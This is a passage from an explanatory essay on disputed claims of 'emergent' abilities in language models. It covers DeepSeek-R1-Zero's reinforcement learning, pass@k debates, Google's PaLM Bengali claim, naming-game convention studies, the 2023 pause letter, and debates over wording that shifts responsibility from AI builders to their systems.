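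DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often, but this did not always help. Liu and colleagues took questions on which it sometimes reflected, generated 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. The researchers note that reflection could still have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches.

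A base model may have a habit without its later gains depending on it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether gains depend on such habits by adding them to a model that lacked them. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both started with low scores, but after the same reinforcement learning Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

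Before reinforcement learning, Qwen was already more likely than Llama to check results, abandon failing approaches, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target. Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama a small set of example solutions containing these habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones, while examples that filled the reasoning section with placeholder tokens left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent. The benefit therefore came from the habits rather than from correct solutions or extra length.

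They then changed the pretraining instead, training Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text that a language model had selected because it showed these habits and had rewritten as questions and answers. After reinforcement learning, this model again matched Qwen, whereas a version trained on similar text with few of the habits improved little.

This is strong evidence that people can decide, through the earlier training text, how much a model will gain from rewards, though it comes from one game and small models. On Countdown, training with rewards also selected among the habits in the examples instead of just copying them. It strengthened checking and backtracking and, when Llama had learned all four habits, weakened the other two.

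### A bias towards long wrong answers

Longer answers may result from the training algorithm rather than from better reasoning. In its original form, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in it. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token counts −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it encourages shorter ones more per token.

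Liu and colleagues removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its answers still got longer as its rewards rose, but they did not keep growing once progress slowed. On tests, its accuracy was about the same and its wrong answers were much shorter.

It is unclear how far this applies to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The formula in DeepSeek's paper does not divide by length, but the code may have done so. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five popular programs for PPO, whose published formula also lacks it. Their measurements of DeepSeek-R1-Zero suggest that the bias was not the main cause of its long answers. The bias would lengthen wrong answers and shorten correct ones, but both grew by about the same factor. Correct answers were 8.0 times as long as the base model's, and wrong answers were 7.9 times as long.

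### Many attempts

The most influential challenge came from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They asked whether trained models can solve problems that their base models cannot, and measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

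A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. On an ordinary test, it would almost always fail that problem.

Training can therefore increase the share of problems a model solves in one attempt while reducing the share it solves when allowed many. For example, a base model might have a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem, while a trained version has a 90 per cent chance on half of the problems and none on the rest. On a single attempt, the trained version would solve 45 per cent of the problems and the base model 2 per cent. With 100 attempts at each problem, the trained version would solve 50 per cent and the base model about 87 per cent.

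Yue and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems that were not in the training set.

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt (%) | Solved within 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
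| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Given up to 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the same base model solved 23, while a version another group had trained with rewards solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a set of programming problems, a different trained model solved one that its starting model did not. Yue and colleagues concluded that training with rewards mostly made existing solutions easier to find. In their tests, a model trained instead on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions stayed ahead of its base model even with many attempts.

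A model given many attempts can reach some correct answers by luck, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one of those answers had valid reasoning. Guessing also can't easily explain the programming results, because a program must pass every test.

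A harder objection is that a solution can be "in" the base model, in the sense of having some probability, and still be too unlikely for anyone to find by sampling. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each step right 70 per cent of the time. It would need about 55 million attempts on average to succeed once. If training on easier problems raised the rate per step to 99 per cent, it would succeed on 61 per cent of attempts. Yue and colleagues accept the principle, since even random tokens would eventually spell out a proof, but reply that their base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts.

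They did not test DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but Guo and colleagues describe its training similarly in the supplement to the Nature paper. Pretraining, they write, enabled the base model to generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and improve the good ones.

### Can rewards create an ability?

The pass@k formula also shows why rewards might fail to teach anything new. With 16 attempts per problem, a model with a 2 per cent success rate produces at least one correct answer for 28 per cent of such problems. With a 0.01 per cent success rate, it does so for about one in 600. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning therefore provide no signal. It proposes training on a planned sequence of problems, called a curriculum, and reports that this can take a model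 beyond what its base model can do.

In May 2025 a team at the chip company Nvidia reported that prolonged reinforcement learning had enabled a small model to solve problems that its starting version failed however many attempts it made. This contradicts the view that rewards can only select among abilities a model already has, though the result may depend on the tasks and on the starting model, which had already learned from a stronger one.

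Controlled experiments give clearer evidence because researchers can control what a model knows beforehand. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), researchers removed every Countdown puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, or a longer version of it, from the training set. A model with 1.5 billion parameters still learned to use these forms. The base model could write such expressions, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 512 attempts. If the starting model had learned the component skills separately, the trained model stayed ahead throughout. Otherwise, the starting model caught up within about 32 attempts.

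*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that having separate skills is not always enough for a model to learn to combine them through rewards. Models had to solve chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. Training with rewards greatly improved performance on chains of three to five problems if the models had earlier seen examples with two. Without such examples, performance did not improve, although the models could solve each problem alone.

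Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether rewards create new abilities or select existing ones depends on the starting model. If the model already produces some complete solutions, rewards make them more common. If it has the component skills but almost never combines them, rewards can teach the combination, provided that a few attempts succeed. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. In tests on three small models, Qu found that rewards brought no improvement when no complete solution appeared during training, even if the component skills were reliable. A modest number of examples of the combination was enough to make the rewards work.

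This explains most but not all of the conflicting results. Qu cites work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning improved many-attempt scores when they applied it directly to pretraining checkpoints, but mainly concentrated existing abilities when they trained on example solutions first. Yue and colleagues also applied it directly to base models in their mathematics tests, but many-attempt scores fell.

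As of late 2026, the evidence is against the claim that rewards can only select among abilities a model already has. But selection still explains much of the gain in single-attempt accuracy for the mathematics models of 2025. Experiments on small models cannot show how much selection contributes in much larger systems, such as those behind the mathematical proofs of 2026.

### In what sense the reasoning emerged

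DeepSeek-R1-Zero fits the untrained sense of "emergent", with qualifications. After pretraining, its developers did not show it how to check its work or reward it for doing so. But they rewarded correct answers, which checking can help to produce, and the base model's training data included many examples of reasoning by people and other models. The case therefore does not fit the stricter version of the untrained sense, in which the training data must contain nothing relevant.

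Guo and colleagues write that they left out human solutions because they expected unrestricted training to encourage new kinds of reasoning. Bommasani and colleagues had described GPT-3's in-context learning as neither trained for nor anticipated. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was also not trained for, but it was anticipated.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether capabilities emerge with scale, because it compares one model before and after training rather than models of different sizes. It is also weak evidence of sudden change, since the only jump in accuracy that the paper singles out came when the researchers raised the limit on response length.

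Press reports repeated DeepSeek's description of a model that taught itself. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) passed on the company's statement that the model had learnt its own reasoning-like strategies, and a textbook, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), reproduces the "aha moment" passage. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for Nature, was more cautious in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. He pointed out that the rewards depend on the final answer, so any dead ends on the way to a correct answer are rewarded too, and that the written "thoughts" may not correspond to how the model solves a problem. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) supports this doubt. The study cut reasoning short at different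 points to see how much the model's answer depended on it, and concluded that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that the reasoning matters to the answer.

Most people used DeepSeek-R1 rather than DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company trained DeepSeek-R1 further because its predecessor mixed languages and was hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, staff rewrote samples of the reasoning in a conversational style, and the model says "I" more often, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to say "we" or avoid the first person. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may inspire unwarranted trust. They attribute the vivid reasoning that users see mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", not to human-like intelligence.

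## Google's claim that its model taught itself Bengali

In April 2023 Scott Pelley, a correspondent on the CBS programme 60 Minutes, told viewers that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". He called these skills emergent properties. His example, in the CBS News transcript *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, was a Google program that had adapted on its own after someone prompted it in "the language of Bangladesh, which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, added that after very little prompting in Bengali, "it can now translate all of Bengali".

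The episode did not name the model, but CBS later told The Daily Beast that it was PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had demonstrated its Bengali at a developers' conference the year before. The demonstrators gave PaLM two sample questions in Bengali, with answers in both Bengali and English. They then asked in Bengali about popular pizza toppings in New York, and PaLM answered correctly. According to the published text of the speech, *Sundar Pichai on stage at I/O 2022*, this was impressive because PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations.

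### The objections

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that PaLM's developers had trained it on Bengali. As BuzzFeed News reported, Google's own paper on the model put Bengali at 0.026 per cent of the training data. That sounds negligible, but PaLM's training data came to about 780 billion tokens:

0.00026 × 780 billion ≈ 203 million tokens

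The Daily Beast took a similar figure, 194 million tokens, from the paper's datasheet. That is about 2,000 novels' worth of text, if a novel is about 100,000 tokens long. Mitchell argued that a prompt in Bengali simply leads such a model to use the Bengali it has already learned.

Jason Post, a Google spokesperson, replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said Google had trained it on "basic sentence completion" in many languages, but not to translate or answer questions, and that it had learned to do those things on its own. This was a much narrower claim than the one Pelley had made to viewers, that PaLM had picked up a language it was never trained to know.

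Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. She also thought Google had caused the surprise itself, writing that if a company creates ignorance about the training data, "of course system performance will be surprising" (quoted by Bjarnason in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, 2023).

Bender's other complaint was about responsibility. Pelley had asked Pichai why Google had turned a system loose on society without fully understanding it, and Pichai replied that nobody fully understands the human mind either. Bender called this a "rhetorical sleight of hand", according to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023). Companies do not release human beings on society, and the comparison encourages viewers to think of a chatbot as a person whose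 behaviour they must put up with. Bender told BuzzFeed News that companies should not be able to "displace that accountability to the so-called AI systems themselves".

The interview only partly fits this description. Pichai avoided Pelley's question, but elsewhere in the programme he said that Google was holding back more advanced versions of its chatbot for testing, which implies that release was the company's decision. Manyika told Pelley that the models had learned from human writing and that "there's nobody there". Pelley himself spoke the most misleading sentence, about a language the model was not trained to know.

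### Searching PaLM's training data

Pichai's statement about parallel sentences was one that people with access to the data could check. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, did so three months after the broadcast. Cherry and Foster worked at Google, and Briakou was at the University of Maryland. They wanted to know how much "incidental bilingualism" PaLM's training text contained, meaning text in two languages that nobody had added on purpose. They worked on passages of up to 2,048 tokens and looked for English alongside any of 44 other languages:

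1. A program labelled the language of every token. A passage counted as bilingual if it had at least ten English tokens in a row and, for most languages, at least five in a row in the other language.
2. The researchers read 100 of the English–French passages themselves. Five were errors, 20 contained ordinary translations and 20 contained looser equivalents, such as summaries. In the other 55 the two languages had different content, as when forum users switched between them.
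3. A second program split the bilingual passages into sentences and converted each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It matched each sentence in the less common language with the closest one in the other, and kept the pair if the two were close enough and passed some further checks, such as having similar lengths.

About 1.4 per cent of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34 per cent contained at least one translated sentence. These passages contained more than 30 million translation pairs, including some in each of the 44 languages. One passage was an English summary of a mathematics paper followed by the same summary in French.

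The search found 43,046 Bengali pairs, compared with 6.6 million for French. Some will be false matches. The researchers checked the quality of the French pairs by training a separate translation system on 3.3 million of them, and it did almost as well as one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection. They did not repeat this check for Bengali, and they expect their tools to be less accurate in some languages than in others. Even if nine in ten of the Bengali pairs were wrong, more than 4,000 would be left, and Pichai's statement would still be false. The search also missed some translations because it could not detect anything shorter than a sentence, such as a dictionary entry.

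Briakou and colleagues also partly answer Bender's question about testing. They had the full PaLM model translate 1,012 sentences from Wikipedia and scored the results from 0 to 100 using BLEU, the word-overlap measure. With five examples in the prompt, PaLM scored 35.4 from Bengali into English and 47.2 from French into English. It could therefore translate Bengali, though less well than French, but a test on encyclopaedia sentences is weak evidence of how well it handles conversation, poetry or dialects.

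PaLM's translation into Bengali depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers gave no examples and named the languages in English, about a third of the output was not in Bengali. They had noticed that translations in the training text often followed the language's name in that language, as in "Français:" for French. When they wrote the prompt this way, 99.5 per cent of the output was in Bengali. This supports Bender's point about ignorance of the data, since the model produced Bengali more reliably once the researchers used what they knew about its training text.

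### Training without the translations

Finding translations in the data does not show that PaLM needed them. To test this, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions with 1 and 8 billion parameters, each on about 100 billion tokens. Some models learned from a sample of the full mixture. For others, the researchers took out the text containing translation pairs, which made up only 0.5 per cent of the sample, and put in other bilingual text. For a third group they replaced all the bilingual text they had detected with text in a single language other than English. These are the BLEU scores for translation into English, with five examples in the prompt:

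| Training text | French, German, Spanish and Italian (average), 1 billion parameters | The same four languages, 8 billion parameters | Bengali, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 14.8 | 30.4 | 5.8 |
| No translation pairs | 8.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| No bilingual text | 6.1 | 25.9 | 2.7 |

In the four European languages, removing the translation pairs lowered the smaller model's score by 40 per cent and the larger model's by 10 per cent. The larger model's Bengali score, already very low, fell by about half. The smaller model could not translate Bengali whatever data it was trained on, scoring 0.2 at best, so these results cannot show whether the pairs matter less for Bengali as models grow.

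A model trained almost entirely on English could still translate a little. With 8 billion parameters and no examples in the prompt, it scored 17.3 on the four European languages, compared with 24.0 for the model trained on the full mixture. On Bengali, which has its own script, the mostly English model scored 0.2. Briakou and colleagues found that this ability was limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet, and they suggest that a larger model makes better use of similarities between languages and of the foreign text their filters missed.

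Nobody retrained the full PaLM without its translations. In the European languages, the loss from removing them fell from 5.9 points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 3.0 in the 8-billion-parameter model. PaLM is about 68 times as large as the latter, which is roughly two more eightfold increases. If the loss halved with each, it would be less than one point at full size. But two model sizes cannot establish a trend, and PaLM also trained on far more text. Briakou and colleagues leave the question to future work.

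### What is left of each claim

CBS's version is wrong, because PaLM had trained on some 200 million tokens of Bengali. Google's reply, in which Post said that the company did not train PaLM to translate, is harder to judge. Nobody set PaLM that task, but a model that learns to complete text will sometimes have to complete a passage in which an English sentence follows its Bengali original, and the best way to predict the English is to translate. Tens of thousands of such passages amount to practice in translation, even though nobody planned it. Post's statement therefore describes the developers' intentions better than it describes the training.

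Mitchell was right about the Bengali text, but knowing a language is not the same as being able to translate it. Translation pairs help a model learn to translate, though the removal tests suggest they do not account for all of its ability. A model that still translates French reasonably well after nearly all bilingual text is removed from its training data must have learned to connect the two languages in some other way, unless the filters missed a great deal. This is the best evidence for Google's side, but it comes from European languages. The Daily Beast overstated the opposite case when it wrote that PaLM had not taught itself a new skill and "already knew the language".

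Rogers and Luccioni distinguish abilities for which a model had no relevant training data from abilities whose relevant data the developers did not know about. Bengali translation is not the first kind, but it is the second if Pichai's statement in 2022 reflected what Google's developers believed. It also looks emergent in the sense of appearing with scale, which neither side raised in the dispute. When translating from Bengali into English with five examples, the models with 1, 8 and 540 billion parameters scored 0.2, 5.8 and 35.4. The largest had trained on nearly eight times as much text, so size is not the only difference.

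The correction spread less widely than the claim. Quartz reported that one of Google's systems had taught itself Bengali although it "wasn't trained to know the language". When the clip later went viral again, NDTV described a model that translated Bengali without being specifically trained to do so, which is closer to what Google had said in its defence.

### Conventions among language models

Researchers had a similar argument in 2025 about whether groups of language models can develop social conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024 preprint, published in Science Advances in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had models play the "naming game". In each round, a program randomly paired two of 24 simulated players, and each of the two chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if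 they didn't. Each player's prompt included its last five rounds but not the fact that it belonged to a group.

In groups made from three of the four models tested, all the players had settled on the same letter by about the fifteenth group-wide round. Some letters won more often than others. In games with only two letters, this happened even when players showed no preference on their first move. The bias came from how players responded to their history. After one pair of failed rounds, a player chose M 85 per cent of the time, but with the letters swapped throughout that history, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. When the researchers added enough players that always used a different letter, the whole group switched to it.

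Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the simulation's rules make players favour the last letter that worked, so agreement is trivial. They also suspected that the models were repeating their training data, which probably included research on such games. They described the game to 14 models and asked each one, ten times, whether the game resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but predicted the outcome less reliably. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that behaviour alone cannot show whether models are organising themselves or imitating published results.

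Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models had described a game between two players. When they asked directly, every model they tested gave that answer all five times. Always repeating the first successful choice is sensible with one partner, but in a group it would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. A memorised script would also not explain why a committed minority can overturn a convention, or why different models favour different letters.

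The reply is persuasive against the idea that the models were reciting a known ending, but less so about the players' individual habits. In data from one two-letter game, players whose first choice succeeded repeated it on their second move 99 per cent of the time, and those whose first choice failed switched 97 per cent of the time. They could have learned both habits from their training text. If players also tend to switch after later failures, that would help explain why committed minorities succeed. Both teams rely on models' answers to questions about a game, which may not reflect what guides their choices while playing.

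The two sides also mean different things by "emergent". Flint Ashery and colleagues use the word for group coordination that arises from local interactions without any central authority, and a group can meet that definition even if every player learned its habits from published research. Barrie and Törnberg want to know whether the behaviour came from the training data. Unlike Briakou and colleagues, who were able to search PaLM's training data, they could not search the data and had to question the models instead. They think the problem will remain intractable for such simulations until researchers have strict control over what the models were trained on.

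## The 2023 open letter and the objection that it hides the builders

A few weeks before CBS broadcast its claim about Bengali, an open letter made emergent abilities a public policy question. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute (FLI) is a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

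The 2023 open letter uses the word "emergent" once. FLI wrote that it did not want to halt AI development in general, only to step back from a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". The letter does not define the term, but the surrounding words suggest abilities that arrive with scale and that nobody can foresee. Elsewhere, FLI describes the laboratories as being in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that even their creators cannot understand or predict, and asks whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace them.

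The demands, by contrast, were about people and institutions. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that the laboratories followed them. If the companies would not stop, governments were to impose a pause. In the longer term, FLI wanted new regulators, tracking of powerful systems and large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic material, certification, public money for safety research and "liability for AI-caused harm". The last phrase describes AI as the cause of the harm, although a person or organization would be liable for it.

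### The answer

FLI supported its warning by citing "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Four of the paper's authors objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Two of the four, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, soon criticised Google's claims about Bengali as well.

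They argued that talk of powerful digital minds makes people believe there is a sentient being behind the text. People then trust the output too readily and attribute actions to the system instead of its builders. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted regulation that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold builders accountable for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected by these systems to have a say, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering model output.

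The two texts overlap more than their tone suggests. Both reject leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders", and both call for regulation. Gebru and colleagues wrote that FLI addressed none of the harms already happening, including the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. That is too strong, since the letter asks whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda. But the letter treats this as a future decision, and it does not mention the workers who label data or the people whose writing and pictures companies used for training. FLI replied in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was also deeply concerned about present harms, including discrimination and the concentration of economic power, and that working on one kind of harm does not rule out working on the other.

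Reuters reported two further objections from Mitchell in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Mitchell said that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", and that the letter's account of AI benefited FLI's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI. FLI suggested measuring power by the total computation in a training run. Such a threshold is easy to check, but a model can outperform others that took more compute to train, as PaLM did on some BIG-Bench tasks.

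The two sides disagreed more deeply about the word "race". FLI believed that the companies might welcome a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to stop alone. Gebru and colleagues answered that the race was a series of decisions that companies made for profit, not a "preordained path". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company under pressure from its rivals is still choosing, even if no company will choose differently until someone imposes the same limits on all of them. But a reader who accepts FLI's account will see a company that carries on as trapped by competition, while a reader who accepts the other account will think the company ought to stop.

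### Credit, blame and grammar

The fullest early statement of the accountability objection came in December 2022, a little over three months before the letter and days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap* (Birhane and Raji, 2022), an article for Wired, described "asymmetries of blame and praise". A model's makers and admirers credit its impressive output to "a mythically autonomous model", leaving out its engineers' decisions, but blame wrong or bigoted output on society or on datasets that they present as naturally occurring. Birhane and Raji argue that these habits depend on each other, and that unless people name the engineering choices behind a success, they will find it almost impossible to assign responsibility for a failure.

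One of their examples concerns Google's search engine, which used an early language model called BERT. A user who searched for how to handle a seizure was advised to hold the person down and put something in the person's mouth, both of which the source had told readers not to do. Years earlier, the linguist Allyson Ettinger had shown that such a model ignores the word "not". It gave the same answers when completing sentences like "a robin is" and "a robin is not", so it got the negated ones wrong every time and the others right. Google had therefore used a model with a known type of flaw where that flaw could kill someone. The case for holding the company responsible rests on that decision, and would be just as strong if BERT had been excellent at everything else.

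Their other main example is Galactica, Meta's tool for scientific writing, which produced a "scientific paper" on the benefits of eating crushed glass. After Meta took the public demonstration offline, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, blamed the users, complaining that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it".

Birhane and Raji say that companies control their models, and could have made different choices and released entirely different ones. The experiments on training data support this, though developers often cannot tell what their choices will produce. Not every company hides the engineering. DeepSeek described its model's "self-evolution", but it also published the reward rules, the template and the length limits, which allowed others to show what its developers had contributed.

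Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, apply the objection to individual sentences. They criticise wording that attributes thought to a system, such as "reasoning" or "understands", and wording that attributes communication to it, as when a user "asks" a chatbot something and it "lies". The wording that matters most for responsibility puts the system "in the driver's seat" by making it the one who acts, as in "ChatGPT helps the students" and "AI systems need more and more power every year". The second example could become "companies are building data centres that use more power every year", so that readers know whose plans to question.

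Bender and Inie recommend describing what people use a system to do, along with its input and output. They would replace "good at", which implies that the model has skills, with "good for". They trace this concern to a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a researcher who names part of a program UNDERSTAND assumes what he should prove. McDermott suggested naming it G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that it understood.

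They also point out that companies build the illusion into the product, through the chat window and the use of "I". In one documented case, DeepSeek chose to rewrite its model's reasoning in a conversational style. Journalists would not undo the illusion by changing their wording.

Grammar is an imperfect guide to responsibility, however. "The bridge collapsed" makes the bridge the subject, but nobody takes it to mean that the engineers are blameless. "The model was trained on stolen books" doesn't treat the model as an agent, yet it still leaves out who trained it. Experiments would be needed to show whether readers blame companies less when a sentence makes the system act.

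Wording is also only one way responsibility gets lost. Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, lists four causes that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996. Many people contribute to a system, so each can point to the others. Software licences deny liability. People accept bugs as a normal feature of software. People also tend to blame the computer, because it is the nearest thing to the harm. Better wording could help with the last of these and perhaps a little with the third, but it would not change the licences.

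### The word "superhuman"

FLI consulted Bengio in writing its letter, and he signed it. He also warns of "superhuman" AI, a word the philosopher Shannon Vallor challenged at a conference in September 2023. Vallor recalls in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* asking how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Bengio replied, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" and asked why silicon could not perform any computation a brain performs. He was later more conciliatory.

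Bengio and Vallor were answering different questions. Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". For Vallor, the word means "human, but more so", as with Superman, who feels and doubts as people do but has extra powers. Cheetahs and aeroplanes are faster than any runner, but people don't call them superhuman. If outperforming people at one task were enough, the first superhuman machine would have been Colossus, which broke codes faster than people could during the Second World War. Requiring a vast array of tasks solves this problem only if a human being is nothing more than a versatile machine for completing tasks.

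Vallor sees the same reduction in OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid activity. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the related argument, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, that such definitions present a choice about what society should value as if it were a technical matter.

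People also use "superhuman" in a narrower sense than Vallor's. They speak of superhuman strength or speed, and of chess programs that play at a superhuman level, without supposing that the program is more than a person in any other way. The article also asserts without argument that AI systems have no experience at all, so its contrast with Superman will be less persuasive to readers who doubt this. But Vallor's objection does not depend on how well the machines perform, so progress on tasks would not answer it. Vallor agrees with Bengio that powerful and unreliable systems urgently need governing, and objects only that calling them superhuman adds nothing to the case for doing so.

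Birhane and Raji fear that talk of autonomous models hides the engineers, while Vallor fears that it lowers people's opinion of human beings in general. That could happen even if every news story named the engineers.

### Three claims that critics often combine

Critics of the word "emergent" tend to make several of the following claims at once:

- The ability is overstated. The system does less than people say, or does it less reliably.
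- The ability is real, but it results from people's choices about data, rewards, tests and release.
- The wording moves responsibility from people to the system.

Gebru and colleagues combine two of these claims in a single passage, objecting to language that "inflates the capabilities" of systems and also misattributes agency. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Tests show whether an ability is overstated, and experiments on training, like those with PaLM's translations, show which choices produced it. Finding out how the wording affects readers requires studies of readers.

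Each can also be true alone. A company might boast that its brilliant engineers have built a program that detects every illness, when it detects very few. This overstates the program's ability but credits the engineers. When Aoyama and colleagues reported that induction heads form sooner or later depending on the batch size, they described a real ability that follows from a human decision, without excusing anyone. Or suppose a chatbot gives a patient harmful advice that no choice of training data could have prevented. A headline saying it "misled a patient" doesn't exaggerate its abilities, but leaves out the clinic that chose to use it that way.

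The claim that an ability is overstated can conflict with the claim that it results from design choices, because an ability that doesn't exist needs no explanation. Both claims can be true when the ability is real but smaller than advertised, as with PaLM's Bengali.

The abilities of 2026 models are strong evidence against a general charge of overstatement. Agents can now do many software engineering tasks under supervision, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Some of the evidence critics relied on in 2022 was bound to become outdated. Birhane and Raji described negation as one of the few linguistic skills that did not improve as models grew. A year later, researchers already knew of tasks on which performance fell as models grew, then improved again in still larger models.

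Bender has continued to make this objection. The Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Bender maintained that current tools share little with the thinking machines of fiction. In the encyclopedia article, Bender calls it "quite suspect" when promoters of language models describe the source of their systems' capabilities as mysterious. They infer a capability from scores on a limited set of test questions, without a theory of how the system gets them right. The reasoning that testers see may only be the modelling of which words tend to follow which. This is a fair criticism of many benchmark claims, partly because of the duplicated test items that Rogers and Luccioni described. It is much weaker against a new proof that a computer has checked, because the proof is correct whatever process produced it, even if people still disagree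 about whether to call that process reasoning.

Particular claims can still be inflated, and success in mathematics does not guarantee success elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that surprising errors do not by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that excelling at one type of task does not establish broader abilities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite researchers who described a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination". Overstatement can also cause harm. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) contrast a 2014 claim that a face-recognition model was "closely approaching human-level performance" with the later false arrest of Robert Williams after a face-recognition error. They note that no mechanism holds researchers accountable when the benefits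 they advertise fail to appear.

The progress of 2026 does not affect the other two claims. A model that proves theorems still has developers who chose its data and rewards, and writers can leave them out of a sentence just as easily. If anything, there is now more credit and more harm to assign. Critics who argue that builders are responsible because their systems are weak take an unnecessary risk, since their argument will seem to fail whenever the systems improve. Kou and colleagues mention the opposite mistake, "criti-hype", in which critics warn about models that work too well and so repeat the advertising. Critics can avoid both mistakes by basing responsibility on the builders' choices, because that argument holds whether or not the system works.

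### Does refusing the words help?

Some writers reply that the critics' vocabulary also hides things. They consider it circular to say that machines cannot reason because reasoning is something machines cannot do. People have revised such concepts before, as when they stopped regarding animals as unfeeling automata, and the behaviour of AI systems is new evidence about where the boundaries lie. On this view, when a system has just found an error in a long argument, insisting that it merely outputs likely words tells the public less about what to expect from it than saying that it reasons.

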